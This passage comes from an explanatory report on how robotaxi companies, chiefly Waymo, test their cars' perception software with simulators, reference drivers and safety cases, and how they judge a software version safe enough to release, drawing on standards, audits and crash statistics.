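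The companies still have a reasonable point that the details of a scene can be unusual. Fires are common, but a fire hidden by smoke, with no cones around it and an open lane leading in, is much less common. Even if a company trains its software on hundreds of emergency scenes, its cars can encounter one with an unfamiliar layout. That is a good reason to have general rules that work without an exact match in the training data, such as slowing down when smoke blocks the sensors.

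Morrison's letter gives neither the number of incidents nor the mileage, so it cannot show whether the cars are getting worse at emergency scenes. Waymo's fleet had grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars, according to Entrepreneur. If each car drove as far as before and failed as often per mile, incidents would also have grown fivefold.

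## Testing before release

Operators test perception before release in several ways, from scoring the detector by itself to driving the whole car through a new city with a person behind the wheel. The cheapest tests cover the most situations but leave out much of what makes perception fail on a real street.

### Scoring a detector on labelled data

For this test, people mark every pedestrian, car and cone in a set of recorded scenes. Engineers then run the detector on the scenes and measure what share of these objects it finds (its recall) and what share of its reports are correct (its precision). A report often counts as correct if the detector's box and the hand-drawn box overlap on at least half of their combined area. If a pedestrian's box is 60 centimetres wide and the detector places it 20 centimetres to one side, the two boxes share 40 centimetres out of 80, so the report just passes.

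The test uses real sensor data, and engineers can repeat it after every change to the software. But an average score hides failures on rare cases. If a collection contained a million pedestrians and 200 of them were lying on the road, a detector that missed all 200 would lose only 0.02 percentage points of recall. Engineers can score such a group separately only if they have thought of it and collected enough examples.

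Recall also doesn't measure whether the detector found the object in time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, links detection to stopping distance. In its test scenario, a car approaches a stop sign, and the detectors must recognise the sign with enough confidence while the car still has room for a comfortable stop. From 30 miles an hour, with one second to react, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet, so rain makes the test harder even if the detector works just as well in it. Across five widely used camera detectors, fog and a low sun reduced performance most, and performance also fell with distance. On a wet, foggy road, the car needs to recognise the sign from farther away, and the detectors are worse at doing so.

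### Props on a closed course

On a closed course, engineers can test the whole car, from its sensors to its brakes, against a staged hazard. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo does this. The team first rehearses with only one road user moving at a time and marks a line that the other participants must not cross. It uses mannequins when a scene would be too dangerous for people. In one scenario, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. In another, someone on a scooter leaves a crosswalk and turns into the car's path, while a parked pickup blocks the view.

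These tests can reveal that a car detects a small or partly hidden person too late. One showed Cruise that its car would hit a toddler-sized dummy with a wing mirror. But a mannequin does not move or reflect laser light exactly as a person does, and staff can stage only a few scenes for each software version. Some scenes, such as those that need a light-rail train or very high speeds, are impractical on a track.

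### Replaying recorded drives

Engineers can also feed old sensor recordings into new software and check whether it detects a pedestrian sooner than the previous version. The recordings contain real glare, rain and clutter, so this is a good test of perception as long as the car's path stays the same. If the new software brakes half a second earlier, the simulated car soon falls metres behind the recorded one, and the later images show the street from the wrong place. Recorded road users also cannot react to the simulated car.

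Waymo replays large amounts of past driving through new versions of its software, which it calls "simulated deployments". According to Kusano and colleagues, this uncovers unknown failures and situations that the old software handled better. The method is less likely to uncover a mistake that both versions make. If neither version detects a chain beside the road, and the car passes without hitting it, the results will not show the miss unless somebody has labelled the chain.

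### Simulators that supply a perfect list of objects

Many simulators leave out the sensors. They give the planning software a list of nearby objects with their exact positions, speeds and types, and test how the car drives. Some academic benchmarks, such as nuPlan, work at this level. In nuPlan, the planning software has to deal with simulated traffic that changes as the drive unfolds, according to *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026).

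A simulator that supplies a ready-made list of objects cannot reveal perception failures, because it bypasses the perception software. In a rerun of Uber's crash in Tempe, the list would from the start include a pedestrian crossing the road at a steady speed. Even Uber's flawed software would probably predict her path and brake in time, and the engineers would record a pass.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models accidents caused by either perception or planning failures. If a car's perception missed one hazard in 1,000, every miss led to a failure, and its planner mishandled one in 10,000 of the hazards it received, the car would fail on about 11 hazards in 10,000. A simulator that gives the planner a perfect list of hazards would reveal only one of those 11 failures.

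Such simulators are still useful for finding planning errors, such as the excessive caution about roadside boxes in the Irvine study. Engineers can also introduce errors into the list, as Nascimento and colleagues did, but they have to decide which ones. To reproduce the Tempe crash this way, someone would have had to anticipate that the software would keep changing a pedestrian's label and discard her tracking history each time.

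### Generating the sensor data

To test perception in an invented scene, a simulator has to produce the raw camera images and lidar points that real sensors would record there. The older method is to build a 3D model of the street and calculate what each sensor would measure, given its range, field of view and noise. Before opening in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo used simulated sensor data to repeat all of its collision tests in light fog.

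Generative simulators learn to produce such data from examples. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced its "World Model", built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo then trained it further to generate lidar data that match the camera images. A company spokeswoman told Transport Topics that older simulators are limited by the road data a fleet has collected, while the new one can create situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered.

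Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the robotaxi drives, rearranging the road and other road users, or describing a scene in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. Changing how the robotaxi drives is harder in some other simulators, which reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D, because the picture breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. A generative model can fill in what the sensors never recorded. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into camera and lidar data for a Waymo car.

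### Whether detectors react to synthetic scenes as they do to real ones

A simulated scene can look realistic to a person and still be a poor test for a detector. Smoke, for example, scatters lidar pulses differently depending on its density. If simulated smoke looks right in the camera images but scatters too many or too few lidar pulses, the car may pass a test that it would fail at a real fire. It may also fail a test that it would pass at a real fire, and engineers would then waste time correcting a fault that exists only in the simulator.

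This is a particular worry for the rarest scenes, which are the main reason to build a generative simulator. Ordinary video contains no lidar data, so the model has to infer what lidar would measure around an elephant or a tornado from the more common objects that Waymo's cars have recorded. Engineers probably have no real measurements to check the results against. Converted dashcam footage has the same problem because the model has to generate lidar points to match the real images.

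The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo announced the model without benchmark results or an independent evaluation. One of Waymo's demonstrations shows a flooded street. About ten weeks later, one of its real cars detected water on a flooded road and drove on. The simulator was not necessarily at fault, because a demonstration is not a test and the failure may have been in planning. But the incident does show that Waymo's ability to simulate floods doesn't guarantee that its cars will handle them.

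There is little published evidence on how simulated scenes differ from real ones. Vassilev and colleagues ran most of their stop-sign experiments in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and compared the results with recordings from a real test vehicle. They describe the comparison as qualitative, so it supports the general pattern but does not measure how closely the simulated and real results agree.

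Kusano and colleagues provide more direct evidence about Waymo's earlier simulator. Before each launch, Waymo runs the same software through about 70 scenarios in simulation and on a track. On the track, a specialist sits behind the wheel but lets the car hit a soft mannequin if it fails to stop. Waymo accepts the simulator if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most runs, the simulated car is at least as far along as the real one at the same moment.

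These criteria make it less likely that the simulator will make the software look better than it is. But they compare the total number of collisions, so a false collision in one simulated test could offset a real one that the simulator missed in another. They also compare the car's movements, which may match even if the detector reported the mannequin at a different distance. A better check would be to regenerate scenes that Waymo's cars have already recorded, run the detector on both versions, and compare when it first reports each object. Waymo may well have done this, but it gave no such results when it announced the World Model.

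### Supervised driving in a new city

Before running cars without a driver in a new city, operators test them there with a trained person behind the wheel. This is the most realistic test of perception because the cars encounter real, cluttered streets, but it is slow to reveal rare hazards.

Kusano and colleagues report that when Waymo moved from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to the denser streets of San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. People on scooters and skateboards passed close to the car at speed 17 times as often. They look much like pedestrians but move faster and turn more suddenly, so a detector that confuses the two will pass the wrong input to the system that predicts their movement. Waymo used these measurements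 to design new tests, including one in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd and runs into the car's path.

When a test driver takes over, engineers can't observe what the car would have done, so they simulate the next few seconds as if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to Waymo's driving in Arizona. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports that Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 and had 47 collisions or minor contacts, 29 of them only in simulation. More than 60 percent of the count therefore depended on the accuracy of Waymo's simulator.

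### The reference driver

Some collisions in tests are unavoidable, so a collision alone does not show that the software is bad. Waymo therefore compares its car with a simulated human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), who is sober and always looking at the hazard. Waymo's researchers acknowledge that no real person drives like this all the time.

The reference driver's response time depends on how quickly a situation becomes clear. At first, the driver expects something ordinary, for example that the car ahead will keep moving. The clock starts at the first evidence against this. A second moment marks when the evidence has become clear, and the interval between the two is called the ramp-up time. Waymo fitted a straight line to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road during crashes and near-crashes:

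response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

With made-up values of 0.4 seconds for *a* and 0.8 for *b*, the driver responds in 0.8 seconds if the hazard takes half a second to become clear, and in 2 seconds if it takes 2 seconds. This is more realistic than a fixed reaction time because people react faster to a car that swerves suddenly than to one that drifts slowly.

The method still requires judgement. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic often offers no clear moment to start timing, and Waymo's annotators mark the two moments by hand, guided by a set of rules. Waymo also chooses *a*, and sets it lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, which makes the reference driver respond faster and so harder to beat.

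Once it responds, the reference driver reaches full braking of 8.3 metres per second squared in a little over a quarter of a second. The simulator also runs versions where it brakes while swerving left or right, and Waymo keeps the best of the three outcomes. A real driver would have to choose without knowing which would work, so this also makes the comparison harder for Waymo's software.

### Replaying fatal crashes

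Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. Waymo then replaced one of the drivers with its software, gave it simulated sensor data, and adjusted the timing so that both parties approached the collision point at the same time.

After exclusions, Waymo's software had to respond to someone else's surprising move in 39 cases. In three, another vehicle hit the car from behind, which the car could not have prevented. In 20 of the other 36, the software avoided the crash through ordinary driving, such as keeping to the speed limit or slowing early. The remaining 16 required hard braking or swerving. For these, the researchers also ran the reference driver, starting from the same position and speed as Waymo's software.

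| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on conflicts avoided | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Intersection conflicts avoided | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Serious-injury risk removed, compared with the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's advantage in collisions avoided comes from only two crashes. If the two drivers were equally good, both crashes would favor Waymo by chance one time in four. The injury results are more convincing because Waymo's software had the lower estimated risk of serious injury in all six conflicts in which at least one driver crashed. That would happen by chance only one time in 64. The software's main advantage was responding sooner.

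The study is much weaker evidence about perception. The researchers did not explore failures of individual parts of the software, and they left most uninvolved traffic out of the reconstructions, so the streets were emptier than real ones. They also excluded crashes where the road layout at the time differed from Waymo's current map, so the simulated car always had a correct map. A car has to rely most on perception where its map is wrong, as in the construction zones where Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed. The results also describe software that is at least four years old. The engineering society SAE International published the study by Scanlon and colleagues in April 2026, but Waymo had released the same results in 2022.

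### Thirteen thousand scenarios

Waymo also uses the reference driver in its routine collision tests. Before launching in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. It sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and its software had to do at least as well as the reference driver in each group, both in total collisions and in those likely to cause serious injury. This prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed but do not give the scores for each group.

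Every scenario begins with a surprising move by another road user, so the tests do not cover many of the failures described in earlier sections, such as hitting a utility pole or driving past a ramp-closure sign. Waymo also concentrates on scenarios hard enough to separate a good driver from a mediocre one. That makes sense for comparing reactions, but a perception failure can cause a crash in a situation that any attentive person would handle. The company relies on other methods for such failures, including hazard analysis and separate tests of its sensing system.

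The tests are also poor at catching needless braking. Waymo's collision count excludes impacts to the rear of its car and any that happen while the car is stationary. Waymo also does not estimate the risk that an evasive manoeuvre will cause a crash with someone outside the original conflict. A car that braked hard for every shadow could therefore score well, even if it would cause rear-end collisions on a real road.

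### Caution before the conflict

The most serious objection to the reference driver is that it takes over too late, starting from the speed and position that Waymo's software has already set. If the software approaches a row of double-parked cars too fast, the reference driver starts at the same speed, and the comparison does not count that speed against Waymo.

In one of the 16 conflicts, for example, the original human driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. The reference driver travelled at Waymo's speed, which was exactly the limit, and did not manage to slow down before impact. Although it was perfectly attentive, its estimated risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the original fatal crash.

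After the Santa Monica collision, Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones, but old drivers have much better safety records. A survey of driver models, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), argues that a reference driver should identify a risk early enough to avoid an unnecessarily intense response. Waymo's reference driver cannot do this, because the software it is compared with controls the car until the emergency begins.

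Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo acknowledge that their comparison covers only what happens after a conflict emerges, and write that a second reference model could evaluate earlier caution. The 20 crashes that Waymo's software avoided without any emergency manoeuvre are also evidence of caution, but the comparison is with people who were involved in fatal crashes, and police reported that many of those drivers were impaired. A careful human driver might have avoided just as many crashes.

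Caution is harder to model than reactions. *Towards the Safety-Relevant Dimension of Driver Behaviour* (2025) notes that purely defensive driving has no clear benchmark and that researchers' datasets rarely document it. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* adds that avoiding a recorded collision is not enough, because a defensive driver also has to anticipate hidden hazards and leave a margin for them. An operator should still be able to measure caution in part by comparing its cars' speeds past schools and double-parked vehicles with those of human drivers who have long, clean records.

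In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD, or "Reference Driver", a model based on active inference, a theory in which people act to minimise surprise (Waymo, 2026). According to Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, ReD simulates how a careful driver updates beliefs and handles uncertainty about what other road users intend. Such a model could in principle slow down before a hazard appears.

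So far, though, Waymo presents ReD as a benchmark for avoiding collisions. The underlying research, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), tested the model on a braking car ahead, an oncoming car that strays into the lane, and a car that fails to yield at an intersection. None of these scenarios tests how slowly a careful person would drive past an SUV that might be hiding a child.

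### New software against old scenarios

A software update can break something that used to work, so Waymo runs each candidate version through a fixed library of scenarios and compares the results with the previous version's. Using the same scenarios makes the comparison fair, and simulation lets the company finish the evaluation within several weeks.

People still have to interpret the results. In one comparison, Kusano and colleagues found that a new software version had more simulated collisions with pedestrians crossing in front of the car. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the software still met the standard set by the reference driver. This decision is reasonable, but it shows that a company can explain away a worse score in a way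 that outsiders cannot check.

Small changes in the number of collisions may also be noise. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, the number of collisions in a group of scenarios usually varied by no more than 1.5 percent of the group's size. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so a difference of five or six collisions could be due to chance.

The larger problem is that a library contains only situations someone has listed. Before its bus crash in 2023, Cruise presumably had no test in which the rear of an articulated bus hid its front. Waymo checked its own library against 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted a collision, and 106 of them, or 25 percent, were missing. Many were ordinary, since 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the library did not include. Waymo added scenarios to cover the missing events,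 but the check could find only gaps that its test drivers had happened to encounter.

Testers cannot list every possible situation. Ten features of a scene with five possible values each, such as the weather or the pedestrian's clothing, give nearly 10 million combinations. Kusano and colleagues estimate that covering every appearance of each object could require hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios. Waymo instead tests representative examples and relies on separate sensing tests to show that the car perceives other versions of an object equally well. This assumption is crucial because many perception failures involve a familiar object that looks or moves unusually, such as a pickup being towed backward.

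### What the companies publish

Waymo publishes by far the most about its testing. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) sets out its general approach, and the later studies explain how it builds scenarios and what counts as a pass. But the company has not released the scenarios, and its accounts of the tests omit miss rates for its detectors. The detailed description of its collision tests dates from 2022, when its cars in San Francisco drove only on roads with speed limits of up to 30 miles an hour, so it provides little evidence about freeways, where Waymo later had a lot of trouble with closures.

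Zoox and Tesla do not appear to have published anything comparable, with a count of scenarios, a standard for passing and a check of the simulator against a real track. Outsiders have to infer gaps in their testing from later failures. When a Zoox car drove into heavy smoke, either the company had not tested for smoke or its tests had missed the problem. Tesla's first safety report lists miles driven without a safety monitor, but this does not show what the company tested before deployment. A simulator for Tesla's cars would not need to generate lidar data, which removes one source of error. But the cars have no lidar to correct a mistake by the cameras, so it would be even more important for the detector to respond to simulated images as it does to real ones.

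## The safety case and the decision to release

After testing, someone must decide whether the evidence is good enough for a car to carry passengers. Waymo organises that decision around a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Other industries developed the method, often after disasters, according to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), a paper by Waymo's safety staff.

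Engineers usually define "acceptably safe" as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if society would find it unacceptable in that context, but the definition does not specify who makes that judgment on society's behalf.

### An argument in five premises

Suppose an operator claims that a particular software version may carry passengers in San Francisco. Its argument needs at least five premises:

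1. The company has identified the hazards the car will meet there.
2. It has reduced the risk from each hazard to a stated level.
3. Its evidence applies to this software version and to San Francisco.
4. Monitoring will catch surprises before they do much harm.
5. The remaining risk is acceptable.

If any premise of the safety case is false, the argument does not show that the car is safe, even if it is. Laying out the argument in steps lets a critic challenge each one, which is impossible when the company offers only a general assurance that it has tested thoroughly.

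### Finding the hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 matters most for perception because it covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a lidar that loses power. If a working detector misses a chain across a driveway, that is a "functional insufficiency" under ISO 21448. NHTSA's administrator applied the same term to robotaxis at emergency scenes.

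Sometimes the engineers never specified the right behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a specification that omits uncommon freeway signs. In other cases the technology isn't capable enough. A radar may have too little range or, in an example from *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a detector may find too few obstacles. Either weakness can stay hidden until a triggering condition, such as fog, exposes it.

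ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four classes. The examples here come from incidents described earlier or are invented.

| | Known to the company | Unknown to the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | An ordinary red light | A strange vehicle that nobody tested but the car handles well |
| **Hazardous** | Heavy smoke, between Zoox's incident in June 2026 and its software update | Presumably, a pickup towed backward at an angle, before Waymo's cars hit one in 2023 |

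Testing uncovers unknown scenarios, and engineers then make the hazardous ones safe by improving the software or keeping cars away from them. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that a company must evaluate known hazards explicitly and use statistical testing to argue that the unknown ones pose little risk. But ISO 21448 does not specify how low that risk must be. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

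In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that the standard assumes a company can find enough of the hazards before release. They argue that this may be impossible if there are a great many hazards and each is very rare. Philip Koopman is the Carnegie Mellon safety expert who commented on the Santa Monica collision, and William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami.

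In the earlier example of 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, about 50 remain unseen after 30 million miles of testing, and a car would meet one of those every 200,000 miles. If there were also 100,000 rarer kinds, each met once every 10 billion miles, a car would meet one of them every 100,000 miles. Testing for 30 million miles would reveal only about 300 of these rarer kinds, so it would hardly reduce the danger they pose.

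A company can detect this problem by tracking how often it discovers new hazards. With only the original 1,000 kinds, discoveries fall from one every 10,000 miles to one every 200,000. With the rarer kinds added, they level off at about one every 100,000 miles. Waymo considers how quickly it is discovering new situations with a high potential for injury. If the rate stays high, a company has reason to delay release or to rely more on general precautions.

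### Adding up the risks

A company can reduce the risk from each hazard to a low level and still have a dangerous car. If each of 1,000 hazards causes a serious injury once in a billion miles, together they cause one every million miles. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require companies to add up risks in this way.

UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends calculating total risk, and it counts damage to property and the environment as well as injuries to people. It sets out what a safety case must address and includes long lists of topics to help engineers consider unusual conditions. It also requires companies to keep measuring safety after release and use the results to improve it. For perception, a useful measure might be how often a car first detects a pedestrian too late to brake gently.

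UL 4600 leaves it to the company to define "safe" in its own safety case, so a company could in principle write a thorough, well-organised argument for a level of safety that most people would consider too low.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, write that Waymo cannot currently combine all its sources of risk into one number, so it weighs them partly by judgement. This is understandable, since the probability of a software bug and the quality of a hazard analysis have no common unit, but it leaves outsiders with no overall figure to check.

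### Evidence for this version, in this city

Every software update makes a company's past miles weaker evidence of how the car it is about to release will drive. Waymo uses data from older versions if it considers that data still relevant to how the new version behaves. Discarding all earlier data after each update would be wasteful, but retraining a network to recognise cones better could also change how it responds to pedestrians. A software update introduced the fault behind Cruise's 2023 bus crash.

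Evidence from one city may not apply to another, even if the operating domain is defined the same way in both. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities where rain stays within the permitted range but is harder to predict in one. Waymo can respond by allowing its cars fewer miles in that city.

Koopman and Widen raise a deeper problem with any safety case that covers only a stated environment. A human driver caught in a sudden downpour can decide to pull over, but a driverless car has to recognise that conditions exceed its limits. The same flaw that puts the car in danger may keep it from recognising the danger. If the training data included too few people in yellow clothing, the software might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, so it would have no reason to become more cautious.

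### Catching surprises after release

Waymo releases new software to its fleet in stages and monitors it more closely at first. Suppose a new version has a fault that causes a serious crash once every 2 million miles, and the fleet drives 6 million miles a week. Releasing it to the whole fleet would lead to about three such crashes in the first week. If Waymo released it to 5 percent of the fleet, those cars would drive only 300,000 miles that week, with a 14 percent chance of such a crash. That limits the harm, but the first week would probably pass without a crash to reveal the fault.

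Near misses are more useful than crashes because they are more common. If the fault causes 100 near misses for every crash, the small release should produce about 15 near misses in a week. But the company has to notice them, and a car that fails to detect an object without hitting it may record an uneventful trip. Staff would need to review video or run a better detector over the recordings to find what the car missed.

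A company can also find a problem and fail to correct it. CBS News reports that, according to the California DMV, the November freeway incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. A safety case therefore has to show that the company can tell whether a fix has worked before it puts the cars back on the same roads.

### How Waymo approves a release

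Waymo's answer to whether the remaining risk is acceptable rests on twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues published in 2025.

| Criterion | What Waymo reviews |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, weak performance, gaps in requirements and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to its requirements |
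| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a reference driver in conflicts that others start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
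| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after Waymo has tried to reduce them |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, and the response to new problems |

None of these measures perception directly, such as by the share of pedestrians that the software detects in time. The hazard analysis and the tests of individual requirements can cover perception, and perception affects all the driving results. But a weak detector could still pass on overall driving results if the situations that expose its weakness are rare.

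Each method has an owner at Waymo who reports the results for a new version. A steering committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and the company's Safety Board decides whether and how to release the software, including how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide them among cities. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though Waymo says that single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

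Favarò and colleagues left numerical targets out of the paper, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That is a good reason not to propose a universal standard yet, but it does not explain why Waymo could not list its own targets. Readers can learn what Waymo measures, but without the targets they can't tell how good a result has to be.

Under the risk management criterion, Waymo sets a deadline for each risk above "very low" and requires staff to review and approve the risk. A version can apparently go into service with some of these known risks still open, as long as the company has approved them and is meeting its deadlines.

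Waymo acknowledges in its 2023 paper that a safety case can also become a collection of favourable evidence. To guard against this, a team separate from the evaluators writes the case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. These are sensible precautions, but everyone involved works for Waymo. Waymo describes the paper, which is not the safety case itself, as "a methods paper, not a results paper".

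### What outside auditors examined

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case program. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check whether staff followed them. They concluded that the program met the international standard ISO 15026-2 and guidance from the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. They also spent several days observing Waymo's remote assistance operation.

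The announcement mentions no test of the car's driving or perception. The audit is therefore evidence that Waymo follows a sound procedure for building its argument, but not that the premises are true. An auditor could confirm that Waymo requires evidence for a claim about pedestrian detection without measuring how many pedestrians the car misses.

In an earlier review, TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's program for working with emergency services and came closer to testing perception. The auditors took part in closed-course tests that included recognising officers' instructions and handling active accident scenes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). But in the May 2026 crash, the car obeyed the officer at first, then moved off after passing traffic hid the officer from its sensors. A test of whether the car recognises a hand signal would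 miss that fault unless something also blocked the car's view of the officer.

Aurora, which works on driverless trucks, has published the structure of its safety case, and the delivery-truck company Gatik has published a framework for having its case assessed. The Zoox and Tesla filings and mileage figures discussed earlier cover defects and distances but do not show how either company decides that a version is ready. Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to make that decision.

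### When a good average is not enough

Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a good average safety record is necessary but not sufficient for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

Koopman imagines a country where every car is autonomous and road deaths have fallen from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He does not expect this to happen. The example shows that people care about who dies and why, as well as how many.

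An average can also credit the software with safety gains that come from other equipment. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a fleet with 10 percent fewer deaths than ordinary cars, entirely because every vehicle has automatic emergency braking. Comparing the fleet with older cars hides the fact that a person driving the same car would be safer than the software.

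Koopman proposes several requirements that a robotaxi must meet together. Besides being as safe as human drivers on average, it should drive as defensively as a competent professional, obey traffic law unless there is a good reason not to, and have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall. It should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, such as children or road workers. A company could not use a low crash rate to excuse failing any of these requirements.

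In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman applies this reasoning to Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. He argues that Waymo should have put stopped buses outside its operating domain until it had solved the problem, for example by avoiding the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but the NTSB is investigating further incidents from January 2026.

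The main objection is that if robotaxis are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road until they meet every requirement means more crashes, and possibly deaths, in the meantime. This is a strong argument against shutting down a whole service over a fault that affects a few trips, but a much weaker one against Koopman's proposal for school buses, because a service that avoids certain streets for a few hours a day keeps most of its safety benefit.

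His requirement about particular groups is harder to apply. Suppose robotaxis are exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and a statistical test wrongly reports extra risk 5 percent of the time. There is then a 64 percent chance that at least one group will appear worse off. Stricter tests reduce these false alarms but need more data, which could take years to collect for a small group such as wheelchair users. Until then, a company would have to rely on targeted tests, such as scoring its detector separately on people in wheelchairs.

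## How rare is rare enough

Operators cannot show that their cars avoid every kind of failure, so they mostly defend their safety with averages. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Robotaxis have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.
2. The comparison is fair.
3. The crash record covers the failures that matter.
4. Deploying robotaxis therefore reduces harm.

The first two premises are strong for Waymo's driving on city streets. The third is much weaker, especially for perception.

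### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares the crashes its cars had over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table gives the number expected at the human rate and the number Waymo's cars had, whoever was at fault. Some counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

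| Kind of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

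The intervals are calculated from the crash counts and account only for random variation in Waymo's total. The calculation treats the human estimate as exact and the crashes as independent. Cars that share a software fault can fail together, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The count of three serious crashes may also rise. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only from a police report, and lists it as "unknown" until the report arrives. But even if three more crashes turned out to be serious, six against 58 would still be a 90 percent reduction.

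The results have been stable as the fleet has grown. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles and found a 96 percent reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent. For serious injuries, Waymo (2026) reported a 92 percent reduction at about 170 million miles and 94 percent at 220 million.

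Most of the serious collisions began with someone else's mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo car, including 48 in which a vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo wrote these accounts itself, but it would be hard to disguise who hit whom in so many crashes.

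Rear-end collisions should also reveal needless braking. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end collisions with injuries, 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected. These made up about half of all their injury crashes, and the reduction was far smaller than the one at intersections. That does not prove that false alarms are common, because a car can do little about a driver who runs into it at a red light. Still, false alarms have not made Waymo's cars worse than human drivers when it comes to rear-end collisions with injuries.

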